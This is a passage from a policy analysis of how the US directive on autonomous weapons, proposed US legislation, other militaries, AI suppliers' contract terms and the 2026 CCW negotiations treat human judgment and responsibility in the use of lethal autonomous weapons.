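The directive adds concrete requirements to its flexible standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". Trained operators must be able to understand the controls easily, see the weapon's status, and switch its functions on and off. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. If the weapon cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or prompt the operator for further input.

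These requirements apply mostly to design and training. The directive sets no minimum time for each decision and no maximum number of targets per operator, although experiments and accidents suggest that both affect whether a person notices an error. An officer with 20 seconds for each target could comply if the screen was clear and the officer had completed the training.

The directive also does not set a numerical error rate. Designers must reduce the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and the directive adds that this does not mean avoiding risk by never attacking. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees work on minimum reliability thresholds, but the public text contains none. This approach resembles Simpson and Müller's idea of a tolerance level, except that the department both sets the level and decides whether a weapon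 has met it.

The directive does not cover software that only proposes targets unless it is part of a weapon. The Maven system, which helped to plan the strikes on Iran, therefore did not need the senior review that a new attack drone would. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole "kill chain", from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That would bring software like Maven under the directive, but it could also apply rules meant for munitions to much of a headquarters' software.

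### Which weapons need senior review

The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must normally approve an autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and again before it enters service. The under secretary for research joins them in the first approval, and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment, that it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that testers can quickly reprogram a weapon that does not behave as intended. If the software, mission, surroundings or targets later change substantially, the weapon needs a new review.

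Exempt weapons include semi-autonomous weapons and those that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. The 2023 version of the directive kept the exemption for supervised weapons that defend crewed bases and ships, and extended it to the defence of uncrewed vehicles. According to Breaking Defense, the rewrite lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and an advisory working group, but no major new limits.

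The exemption covers the frigate's automatic mode in case A because the crew supervises it and it shoots at missiles. It would not cover a mode that automatically fired back at the launch site on the coast, because destroying the site goes beyond intercepting an attack.

In case B, the drone is semi-autonomous while the crew chooses the truck, but autonomous if it loses its link and then chooses one itself. Under the directive, an operator can select a "specific target group" in advance, but not a general class of target or a particular model, so being able to recognise a type of truck is not enough to keep the drone semi-autonomous. A commander who enabled the autonomous mode without the senior officials' approval would breach the directive, even if the strike hit enemy artillery. It is still unclear how the directive applies to a case Just Security raises, in which a tank formation scatters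 before the drones arrive.

The public has little evidence of how strict the review is. In 2019 the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through the review, according to Lawfare. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report annually through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

### The waiver for urgent military need

The directive allows the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review in "cases of urgent military need" at the request of any of the officials who conduct the reviews. It does not define urgent military need, require a waiver to expire, or limit a waiver to a single war or a fixed number of weapons.

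The waiver leaves the rest of the directive in force. The weapon's design must still allow appropriate levels of human judgment, its developers must test it, and its users must obey the law of war. Lawyers must also review the weapon, though this is less obvious in the 2023 waiver than in the 2012 one, which expressly kept the legal review. The 2023 waiver covers the whole section on senior review, so no senior panel has to confirm that the lawyers have finished their work, but a separate paragraph still requires the services to ensure that legal reviews take place.

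A waiver would not help the captain in case A, who has 83 seconds and already has an exempt weapon. It matters more in a crisis or war that lasts for weeks. Suppose jamming defeats most of an army's drones, a supplier offers software that would let them choose trucks to attack on their own, and a commander asks for it at once. Testers would have had less time than usual to produce results, but the deputy secretary could grant the request without waiting for three officials to examine them.

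A waiver clause can be justified because armies at war improvise, and without a lawful exception they might ignore the directive or describe the drones as semi-autonomous. A waiver at least identifies one civilian who allowed the weapon into use. But that official may know only what the people requesting the weapon have said, and so may not understand its limits well enough to authorise it in advance. An expiry date would help, because a weapon fielded in an emergency could otherwise stay in service long afterwards without senior review.

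Congress added some outside scrutiny in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which requires the Pentagon to notify it of any waiver. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws, records that the same section also covers legal reviews. Members of Congress can then question a waiver, but they would need other legislation to reverse it.

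### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The protocol has more than 170 parties, but only a minority are known to have a regular procedure for these reviews. The United States has not ratified the protocol and conducts reviews under its own policy. Its directive requires them for modifications as well as for new weapons.

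A legal review can set conditions on a weapon's use. Lawyers might find the drone in case B lawful over open country but not near a town where families drive similar trucks. This condition protects those families only if the commander who launches the drone is told about it.

Lawyers can review a rifle without knowing where a soldier will fire it, because the soldier will judge each shot. In an autonomous weapon, software replaces part of that judgement, so reviewers need test results from the places where the weapon will operate. If the weapon learns during a mission, its review can be out of date before the mission ends. Wartime software may also change every few weeks, so someone has to decide which updates amount to a new weapon. It is also disputed whether software that only ranks targets is a "means or method of warfare".

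Article 36 does not require states to publish their reviews or submit them to anyone else. It also does not specify who is responsible for an attack. A careful review helps show what a commander could have known, but finding that a weapon can be used lawfully does not make any particular strike lawful.

### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. The memorandum also called for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Regular reviews make sense because the technology changes quickly. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on it would be out of date within six months. But each review also gives officials an opportunity to remove safeguards.

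The memorandum followed a January strategy for an "AI-first" force, issued by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) warned that the strategy had apparently removed the requirement for human judgment over autonomous weapons. The requirement had probably not yet been removed, since the Congressional Research Service still described it as policy in late March. Liang reads the strategy more cautiously, as implying that the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

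Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum. His six questions covered the following points:

- How the new directive would prevent attacks on American forces by mistake, including mistakes that begin with a recommendation from targeting software.
- Whether the department had assessed if adversaries might use incidents with autonomous weapons to turn allies against American bases.
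- How it would balance speed against the risk that an enemy manipulates a weapon into hitting friendly troops or civilians.
- What protects civilians in the countries that host American forces.
- Whether those countries' governments receive briefings on the weapons.
- Which staff are responsible for preventing and responding to civilian harm.

The questions about manipulation deserve more attention than they usually get. Testers can estimate how often a weapon makes mistakes by chance, but an enemy looks for conditions in which it always makes them. A shorter test programme leaves more of those conditions for the enemy to find first. None of the six questions covers who would be responsible for such an attack. Gallego told NOTUS the following week that he had received no reply.

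Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version at the Pentagon, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the armed forces to prioritize reliability in the weapons they deploy. Soldiers' interest in weapons that do not hit their own side is a good reason to expect the armed forces to guard against friendly fire, but a weaker reason to expect them to protect foreign civilians, whose deaths do not endanger the user.

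The 90 days ended on 3 September. In late July, Just Security described the update as still pending, and no new version is publicly known. The January 2023 directive is therefore the latest public version. A 2023 law requires the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees of any change within 30 days and explain it, so those committees could know of a revision that the public does not.

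Press reports in July of a classified revision probably stem from a different document, the joint targeting doctrine, which guides how staffs find, assess and assign targets. The Pentagon approved a new version in April. Bloomberg, which saw the unpublished text, reported on it in June, according to Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*. A person started each action under the old procedure, but the new doctrine describes systems in which AI could start some steps while a person supervises. A defence official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets by themselves.

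Both accounts can be true. Software might open a file on a building, request satellite images and propose a weapon before any officer has looked, while an officer still orders the strike. People would then be on the loop during planning and in the loop for the attack. But an officer who first sees a target as a finished proposal has lost the chance to form an independent opinion beforehand, and forming one is among the few things that seem to reduce automation bias.

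A manual can also be unpublished without being classified. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online* describes an earlier manual that contained no state secrets but was labeled for official use only. The Joint Staff released its targeting publication in 2013, after the researcher Micah Zenko filed a freedom of information request.

### A command for autonomous warfare

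Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in a speech on 30 September, while the directive was still awaiting revision. It would be the twelfth combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026). The Brennan Center reports that the Pentagon had already requested $13.4 billion for autonomous weapons for 2026.

Under a memo of 30 November, the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander for the Autonomous Warfare Command by 7 January 2027 and to have the command working in an initial form by 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Creating a combatant command of this kind requires legislation. If Congress does not provide it, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.

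Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", which could include buying equipment and shaping careers. Directive 3000.09 mostly separates these jobs from fighting. The services develop, test and review weapons, and combatant commanders use them. A command that did both would make responsibility easier to trace, because one four-star officer could be held to account for everything from purchase to use. But that officer would also be under pressure to field drones quickly while having a say in whether they were ready. Special Operations Command already combines the two roles. The senior review would still provide an outside check, unless the deputy secretary waived it.

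### Two attempts at a statute

A directive can be withdrawn without a vote, so some senators want to put its main requirements into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's June draft of the 2027 defence bill includes the phrase "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". This is very close to "final human responsibility", but "ultimate" is as ambiguous as "final", and the phrase does not specify who is responsible or at what moment.

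The draft's operative rules are narrower. NOTUS reports that they would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons, and give Congress details of safety tests. The draft does not define that judgment. If the Pentagon continued to define "appropriate", it could change the law's meaning by changing its own directive. Even so, a statute would stop officials from dropping the requirement altogether.

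The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026), a bill from two Democratic senators, would make it policy to use as much autonomy and AI as practicable, under "continuous and rigorous human oversight". It would require personnel to monitor AI-enabled autonomous weapons consistently and to have a way to switch them off.

The bill sorts weapons into two "levels of human judgment" according to the risk they pose to life if they fail. Level 1 weapons pose little or no risk, and Level 2 weapons pose a moderate or high risk. The bill does not specify how much judgment either level requires, and weapons on both levels go through the same review. A better version would attach a duty to each level, for instance that a named officer must approve the area, duration and targets of every Level 2 mission.

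| | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Coons–Reed bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves a weapon | Three senior officials before development and three before fielding | One under secretary, who consults the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before fielding |
| How long approval lasts | Until the weapon or its use changes substantially | Three years |
| What officials can waive in an emergency | The senior review | The updated legal review before fielding |
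| Exempt defensive weapons | Supervised defence of crewed bases and ships, and of uncrewed vehicles | Similar, but without the condition that people be at the base or on the ship |

In an emergency, the directive still requires lawyers to review the weapon but allows the senior officials' approval to be waived. Under the bill, the under secretary must still approve the weapon but may postpone the updated legal review, even for more than a year, during a real conflict or for a "compelling national interest". A weapon could then be used in war with only the preliminary legal review done before its development. Neither text provides for an automatic review once the emergency is over.

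The bill also has an exception for weapons that nobody continuously monitors. The secretary must find such a weapon safer and more reliable than the supervised alternatives, then notify the defence committees, any of which can object within 30 days. This would put Arkin's argument into law by allowing less supervision where machines do better without it. The Pentagon would also have to make the comparison that nobody has published. Courts may strike down the committees' power to object, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that one chamber of Congress cannot overturn an executive decision by itself.

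Neither proposal was law in December 2026. The committee's June wording will take effect only if it is in the negotiated defence bill of 8 December and Congress passes that bill. The Coons–Reed bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless both chambers pass it or include its contents in another law before then.

### Other armed forces

No other major military power is known to have published anything as detailed as the American directive, but the other powers' public positions differ on who must decide and who is accountable.

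Britain comes closest to a general requirement of human involvement. Its defence ministry's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) rejects weapons that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" throughout their life. The ministry also wants human responsibility for the outcomes of AI systems to be clearly established, and in 2024 it told its main organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI. These officers oversee how their organisation adopts the technology, but would not necessarily answer for a particular strike. Britain says it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any, but it has declined to define them precisely, which makes the promise hard to check.

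Russia is more definite about who is responsible. In papers for the Geneva talks, it holds the official who sets an autonomous weapon's task and orders its use responsible for that use. This is prior authorisation, which has the advantage of identifying one person but does not ensure that this official understands the weapon. Russia also rejects outside rules on how to exercise control. Just Security reports that Russian forces began using the V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence calls an autonomous loitering munition, in February 2025. It can reportedly find and attack targets without contact with an operator.

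China called for human control over military AI in a 2021 position paper but has published no comparable rules for its own commanders. A commander and a political commissar lead each Chinese unit together, under a Communist Party committee, so leaving decisions to people may not make any one person answerable for them.

Israel's army maintains that its AI tools only assist analysts and that people approve each attack. As stated, this requirement is stricter than the American one. The reports about Lavender concern what that approval involved in practice.

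Ukraine has the most recent experience but no detailed public doctrine. Its officials have generally said that a person makes the final decision to strike. In Operation Spiderweb, the June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, operators selected the targets on their screens, according to Just Security. The drones could adjust their course after losing the radio signal and pick out targets with onboard computer vision, so the software partly determined how to complete a strike on a target that a person had chosen. Worsening jamming gives Ukraine good reason to leave more to the software, and no published rule limits how much it may do so.

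The AI principles that NATO members adopted in 2021 include "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and "clear human responsibility". The alliance has no criminal courts, so each member must enforce these principles under its own law, and members that share software may judge it differently. In 2025 NATO bought a version of the Maven system, whose target proposals could reach officers from countries with different legal duties.

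An essay on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, describes the same problem from a commander's position. Australian officers fight alongside allies but answer to Australian law. They may have 90 seconds to decide on a recommendation from software that they did not build and cannot fully audit. They cannot rely on an ally's approval of the software, and they may have no national standard to use instead, because Australia's defence AI policy of March 2026, the essay notes, contains principles but does not yet define an operational standard.

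### Suppliers' terms and the Anthropic dispute

Companies can also limit how armed forces use their products. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had a Pentagon contract worth up to 200 million dollars. Its terms ruled out mass surveillance within the United States and fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 the Pentagon decided that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop the two exceptions, and Hegseth gave it until 27 February to change its mind.

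Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run weapons without human involvement. He did not reject autonomous weapons in principle and offered to help with research to make them more reliable. He also argued that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible.

The Pentagon replied that it had no plans for either use, but that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. Officials also feared that a supplier might object during an emergency. *The Washington Post* reported that they had asked Amodei whether the military could use Claude against a nuclear missile flying towards the United States. According to a defence official, Amodei answered that they could call the company to work it out. Anthropic called this account false and said it had agreed to let the military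 use Claude for missile defence.

Both sides appealed to human responsibility. The Pentagon is right that officers and elected leaders, not suppliers, answer for a war, so a company's veto would separate power from accountability. But a maker often knows a model's weaknesses best. In Sparrow's account, a programmer who warns the buyer passes the risk to the buyer. Anthropic wanted to go further and withhold the product from a use it considered unsafe, as an engineer might refuse to certify a bridge. The refusal is easier to defend when it rests on evidence about reliability, which the Pentagon could test, than as a permanent judgement about policy.

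About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Later that day Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might expose the government to sabotage or espionage. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation. Both rulings were preliminary and did not decide whether the government may punish a supplier for insisting on such terms.

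The war against Iran began the day after the deadline, and Claude reportedly helped to propose targets in it. That did not violate Anthropic's restriction, which concerned weapons that attack without a person. The contract dispute was therefore about a use that the Pentagon said it did not plan. Neither side questioned Claude's use in proposing targets, which was the use that affected the war. A supplier worried about officers approving targets too quickly would need different terms, such as a minimum review time or access to records of how often officers reject a proposal. These would be hard to enforce, because the supplier can see little of what happens on classified networks.

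OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the evening of the deadline. The published terms bar OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". The directive requires human judgment, not human control, so this clause may rule out very little. The second safeguard OpenAI cited is that its models would run only on remote servers, not on the weapons themselves, which means a drone that has lost its connection could not use them.

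Google's contract for classified work reportedly calls for appropriate human oversight of autonomous weapons but gives the company no right to veto lawful operations. Fudan University's account of American military AI cites a Pentagon statement that using several suppliers keeps the armed forces from depending on any one of them. Having several suppliers also lets the Pentagon replace a company that refuses to allow a particular use, as long as another capable company will allow it.

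## How international agreements state the principle

Rival states can commit to the same rule only by agreeing on it, because a supplier's contract restrains one customer and a directive binds one country's forces. The most detailed attempt at such an agreement so far is document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, the report that the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts adopted in Geneva on 4 September 2026. It contains a non-binding "set of elements of an instrument", meaning building blocks for a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapon systems.

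The CCW has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia and China, and the group works by consensus, so any party can block a sentence. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told a preparatory meeting that month that the group had spent 30 days in formal meetings over three years, according to the United Nations transcript. On the last evening he proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic device that lets a meeting continue while its official date stays the same. This may explain why The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) dates the agreement to the Saturday.

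### What states cut

The draft of 18 December 2025 is a useful baseline because it shows what the group had provisionally accepted before the final year of bargaining. 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in a South Korean news weekly, compares the adopted text with a June 2026 draft and finds that many of the draft's safeguards were removed. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental.

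| Subject | December 2025 draft | Adopted text | Who wanted the change, and who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Control and human judgement | Israel and Britain supported it; Pakistan and Norway preferred the old order |
| Weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires | Use prohibited | Prohibition deleted | Israel and the United States objected to the wording; Austria defended it |
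| Making, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law of war | States "shall refrain" | Deleted | Some states rejected "shall"; Austria and Brazil regretted the loss |
| Number of attacks a weapon may carry out by itself | One of the limits to set | Deleted | Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC asked for it back |
| Changes to the mission | The weapon cannot make significant ones without a person | Deleted, according to 한겨레21 | Israel wanted to forbid only changes that would violate the law |
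| Knowledge of the weapon | Its capabilities and limitations "are understood" | Its use and anticipated effects can be understood | The chair, who thought understanding hard to guarantee |
| Responsibility | Stays with states and people, never machines | Measures on responsibility and accountability kept | Little open dispute |

The prohibition on weapons with unforeseeable effects is the most serious loss. Israel argued that the law of war requires a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm from the information available, but does not require foreseeing a weapon's effects before using it. The United States called the prohibition redundant because another paragraph already allowed use only in accordance with international law. Austria replied that the prohibition had been in the drafts for a long time and that no delegation had questioned it.

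Israel is right that the law does not require perfect foresight, but the draft did not require it either. It prohibited use only if users could not anticipate and limit the effects "as required by IHL in the circumstances of their use". The American argument is legally stronger, because a general duty to obey the law of war does cover such weapons. But when the commander in case B does not know how the drone will behave on a road full of families, a rule about foreseeable effects gives more guidance on whether to release it than an instruction to act lawfully does.

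The June draft had also required that states be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain how a weapon works. Russia, India and Israel said that terms such as "explainable" and "traceable" were unclear. The next day, a delegate from the University of Nottingham offered definitions, describing traceability, for instance, as recording and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Türkiye objected that absolute predictability was unrealistic for systems that learn, and Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for that. The adopted text contains none of the four terms. Moon A-young, who heads a Korean peace group and watched the session, told 한겨레21 that the omission weakens the basis for finding out what went wrong after an accident.

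It is less certain what happened to the clause on mission changes. 한겨레21 lists it among the deletions, but a few hours before adoption Türkiye was still giving its interpretation of a paragraph 36(d) on mission parameters. Negotiators either removed the clause that evening or kept a weaker version.

States disagreed much less about responsibility. The GGE on LAWS draft required them to ensure individual accountability and have effective internal means of investigating incidents. According to the UN transcript, Armenia on 3 September welcomed that the revised text kept human responsibility, accountability and a responsible human chain of command. By then the chair had cut one of the last paragraphs, apparently the one on investigations, down to its essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters".

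States thus found it easier to agree that people are responsible than to agree on what those people must know or be able to do. The negotiations left answerability largely unchanged but removed several provisions that supported prior authorisation, which depends on an identified person understanding a weapon's limits. If somebody can acquire that knowledge, the philosophers' tracing condition is nearly met, because it requires only that a person be in a position to understand. The commander who launches the weapon may still not have understood it.

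### The word order of control

Putting "control" before "human judgement" means that the word "human" describes only the judgement. Pakistan objected that a reader could conclude a machine might control itself. It also wanted judgement to come first, because judgement determines what the law requires and control puts it into effect. The UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate, also records the case for the new order. Israel said that the phrase "human judgement and control" strongly invited a reading of ongoing control over the weapon while it operates. Britain argued that human control is only part of what compliance needs, since armed forces also place controls on the equipment.

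Britain has a point, because a geographical limit in a drone's software restrains the drone even when nobody is watching. But a person chose that limit, and the text could have covered such limits by describing control as direct or indirect, as the chair's proposal did. Greece also preferred the old order, but could support the new one because the text made clear that human beings exercise control.

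The proposal's next sentence, which mattered more, allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the anticipated effects that an attack will comply with the law. Pakistan feared that an honest forecast could then replace control altogether, because a commander who had acted with care would have met the requirement whatever the weapon could do afterwards. Norway added that attackers have a duty of constant care and must reassess when circumstances change. Both countries favoured wording, based on an Irish proposal, that would also require people to remain able to act on their judgement while the weapon operates.

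Singapore replied that this was impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Norway denied that its version required constant control. It explained that if the law requires a judgement at some moment, a person must be able to apply that judgement to the weapon then.

In case A, the frigate's crew could probably meet the Norwegian version, because they set the limits in advance and can switch off the automatic mode if an airliner appears. In case B, suppose a patrol reports families on the road after the drone has lost its link. The commander's earlier determination might be enough under the chair's proposal, but it would not be enough under the Norwegian version unless someone had set the drone to turn back when it lost contact.

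Just before adoption, Türkiye said that references to control and human judgement do not create new legal standards and should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. It also understood paragraph 36(d) to allow autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within limits that a person had already authorised. The chair agreed to put the statement in the record, according to the UN transcript.

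Türkiye's statement about constant control was a smaller concession than it might seem, because Norway and Pakistan had already accepted wording that expressly did not imply such control. The ICRC also told the same meeting that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. A requirement that a person approve each attack was therefore never close to becoming the common standard. The disagreement was about whether a person must keep some ability to act after activation, and Türkiye's statement does not settle that question.

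### "Shall", "must" and "should"

In a treaty, "shall" creates a duty and "should" makes a recommendation. "Must" is harder to interpret in a nonbinding document, where it usually restates a duty that states already have from another source.

Some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language in the paragraph on making and transferring unlawful weapons. The chair thought "should" would water down existing obligations by turning something the law already forbids into something states ought to avoid. So he removed the paragraph and left the matter to future negotiations. His caution was reasonable, since a government could later cite a weak sentence as evidence that the underlying rule is weak.

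Türkiye interpreted "must" narrowly, as reflecting existing obligations, which apply to each state only as far as that state has accepted them. Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, added that in agreeing to the paragraphs it did not concede that they describe customary law, which binds states whatever treaties they have signed. On this reading, two governments can accept the same sentence, such as the one on legal reviews of new weapons, and have different obligations under it.

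A similar argument arose over the list of practical measures, such as limits on area and duration. Israel called them tools that may help in particular circumstances, and wanted the list to begin with "can include, where appropriate". It understood that South Korea and the United States agreed. Canada also denied that the measures were existing or cumulative obligations. Bangladesh, Egypt and the ICRC wanted all the measures to be required. The ICRC pointed out that the measures were already general, with no maximum area or number of hours, and that some required only that users be able to do something, such as switch the weapon off.

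The chair proposed opening wording that made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. Norway called it "quite clever", and Pakistan could accept it as long as states did not pick and choose from the list. Such ambiguity lets 128 states reach consensus, but it also means that an army could limit the area and duration of every mission, or of very few, and claim to follow the text in either case.

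### Does control add to existing law?

Israel maintains that the existing law of war is sufficient and that human control is a means of complying with it, not a separate rule. Russia also treats human control as a means of compliance. The ICRC partly agrees, since it derives control from existing rules rather than presenting it as a new standard. An attacker must be able to anticipate a weapon's effects to judge proportionality, and must be able to direct and limit those effects to act on that judgement.

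This derivation seems sound, but it supports control over a weapon's effects, not over the machine. A commander might control the effects by limiting the weapon to ten minutes over empty sea, yet have no contact with it after launch. The group had discussed this distinction since at least 2025, when the chair asked delegations whether the law always requires direct control while a target is being selected and attacked, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

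More specific limits are harder to find in existing law. No treaty provision caps the number of attacks a weapon may make before someone authorises it again. Norway defended such a cap as a very practical way to keep a weapon's actions in line with what its commander intended. That is a good reason to adopt the cap as a new rule, but it does not show that existing law requires one. Those who insist that control adds nothing to the law and those who want a detailed list of controls hold incompatible views on whether the list would restate existing law or add to it.

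### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Paragraph 25 of the report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weaponry and other technology, "operating together", that is capable of finding, choosing and attacking a target, with lethal results, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The chair recorded that "capable" applies to everything after it. The group considered but did not adopt definitions based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. According to another UN transcript, Nigeria, speaking as an observer, supported the focus on capability as clear and technologically neutral.

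A definition based on capability includes weapons that people normally operate by hand. A frigate's gun that can attack by itself and could kill someone counts even while an officer approves every shot. A maker therefore cannot exempt a drone by advertising a human operator. But the fact that a weapon meets the definition shows little about how an army uses it, so agreements have to rely mostly on their rules on use.

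Some states asked how the definition applies when a commander picks a "specific group of targets" in advance. The chair's recorded understanding is that a weapon may fall outside the definition if the people planning the attack identified the group themselves, for example a particular formation. It remains inside if they named only a class of objects and the weapon selects which members to attack. The drone in case B, which searches for a type of truck, is inside the definition, as is a Harpy searching for a type of radar. A swarm sent against one column of tanks may be outside it, at least until the tanks scatter and the drones encounter others of the same kind.

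The phrase "operating together" replaced "functionally integrated". The chair said that the new phrase meant the same thing and that delegations would all read it the same way. The lawyer Aurel Sari, writing for EJIL: Talk!, doubts this. A military weather station may supply a missile battery with data although the battery can fire without it. The old wording excluded such a station, but the new wording might not. If a sensor or an analytical program counts as part of a weapon merely because it *could* supply one with data, states may have to review its legality. Software that proposes targets to an officer still seems to fall outside the definition as long as the officer selects what to attack.

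### The ICRC's two tiers

The ICRC wants states to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict others. It welcomed the July 2026 draft as a sufficient basis for negotiations but proposed two additions. The first would ban the development and use of autonomous weapons that target people. The second would limit the targets of all other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature.

The ICRC also cites risks beyond the battlefield to support the ban. Police or border forces could acquire weapons that target people, but human rights law allows them to use force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort. A machine that fires when it recognises a person is very unlikely to meet that test. Armed groups and criminals might also acquire or modify such weapons.

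The restriction would bar using the weapons against objects such as trucks and buses, which may have returned to civilian use before the strike. The December draft had limited the weapons to "military objects", a limit that the ICRC treats as an earlier version of its proposal. The July draft dropped that limit.

Since 2021 the ICRC has also called for limits on duration, area and scale, for keeping the weapons away from civilians, and for human supervision with the ability to intervene. Most of this proposal removes situations in which a responsible person would have to predict too much, without mentioning responsibility. The frigate in case A could go on shooting down missiles automatically, but the commander in case B could not let the drone choose among trucks, because trucks are military only while an army uses them.

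The strongest objection is that the proposal writes the limits of today's technology into law. If software could one day tell an army truck from a civilian one better than a pilot can, the restriction would still forbid its use. The ICRC can answer that the truck's role may change faster than any sensor can detect, but that is partly a prediction about sensors. The ban on targeting people depends less on such predictions because it is also supported by the dangers of the weapons spreading and of police using them.

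### The Review Conference of November 2026

The experts' report recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work would continue. The parties hold a review conference about every five years. Supporters of a treaty wanted a mandate to negotiate one.

In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's draft. A year later the number was above 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties to the CCW among them. That is just over half of the 128 parties, enough to win a vote but not to produce consensus. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch accepted that the adopted text did not reflect all the progress made, but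 judged it a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

*AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes two timetables proposed before the conference. Seven countries from different regions proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the responsible committee, suggested 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by 2028. A protocol is an annex to the CCW that binds the states that accept it.

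The conference ran from 16 to 21 November, a day longer than planned. The parties agreed on a two-year mandate to develop an instrument, without deciding whether it will be legally binding. They could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this failure to American and Russian opposition. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) calls the result minimal.

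Russia, which opposed new restrictions, wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. The United States has long preferred non-binding measures based on existing law. China supported further development of rules within the CCW and a mandate that everyone could accept. In 2022 it had proposed banning a narrow class of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, for which one criterion was being impossible to stop once launched. Few weapons in service would meet all the criteria, so China can support a ban with little effect on its own forces.

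European governments took different positions. Austria asked for negotiations on a protocol, warning that another mandate only to deliberate would settle nothing. Switzerland regarded the September text as a minimum basis for the next phase. Britain wanted a new mandate with broad support and did not call for a treaty at the preparatory meeting. France stressed that the elements were not a treaty and that states could refine them later. Türkiye insisted that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding agreement.

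The new mandate goes slightly further than the 2023 one, under which the group was to formulate only *elements* of an instrument. But states still haven't settled whether the instrument will be legally binding, a question they have postponed since at least 2019. Halfway through the conference, a tally by the campaign Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, showed how far the majority was from securing one.

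### Votes in the General Assembly

No country has a veto in the United Nations General Assembly. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every member state, has voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons each autumn since 2023. There were 164 votes in favour in 2023, 161 in 2024, 156 in 2025 and, according to Løvold, 163 on 29 October 2026. The full Assembly normally confirms such resolutions in December.

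Russia has opposed the resolutions from the start. The United States voted for the first two and against the third. The resolutions are not binding, and a vote in favour does not commit a government to a treaty. The 2023 resolution asked the secretary-general to collect states' views, and the next one set up consultations in New York that were open to countries outside the CCW. These requests are modest, which helps to explain why so many states support the resolutions.

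The secretary-general, António Guterres, had asked for much more. According to UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, he recommended in 2023 that states conclude a treaty prohibiting autonomous weapons that function without human control or oversight and cannot comply with the law of war. He recommended a deadline of 2026, which states will miss.

### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

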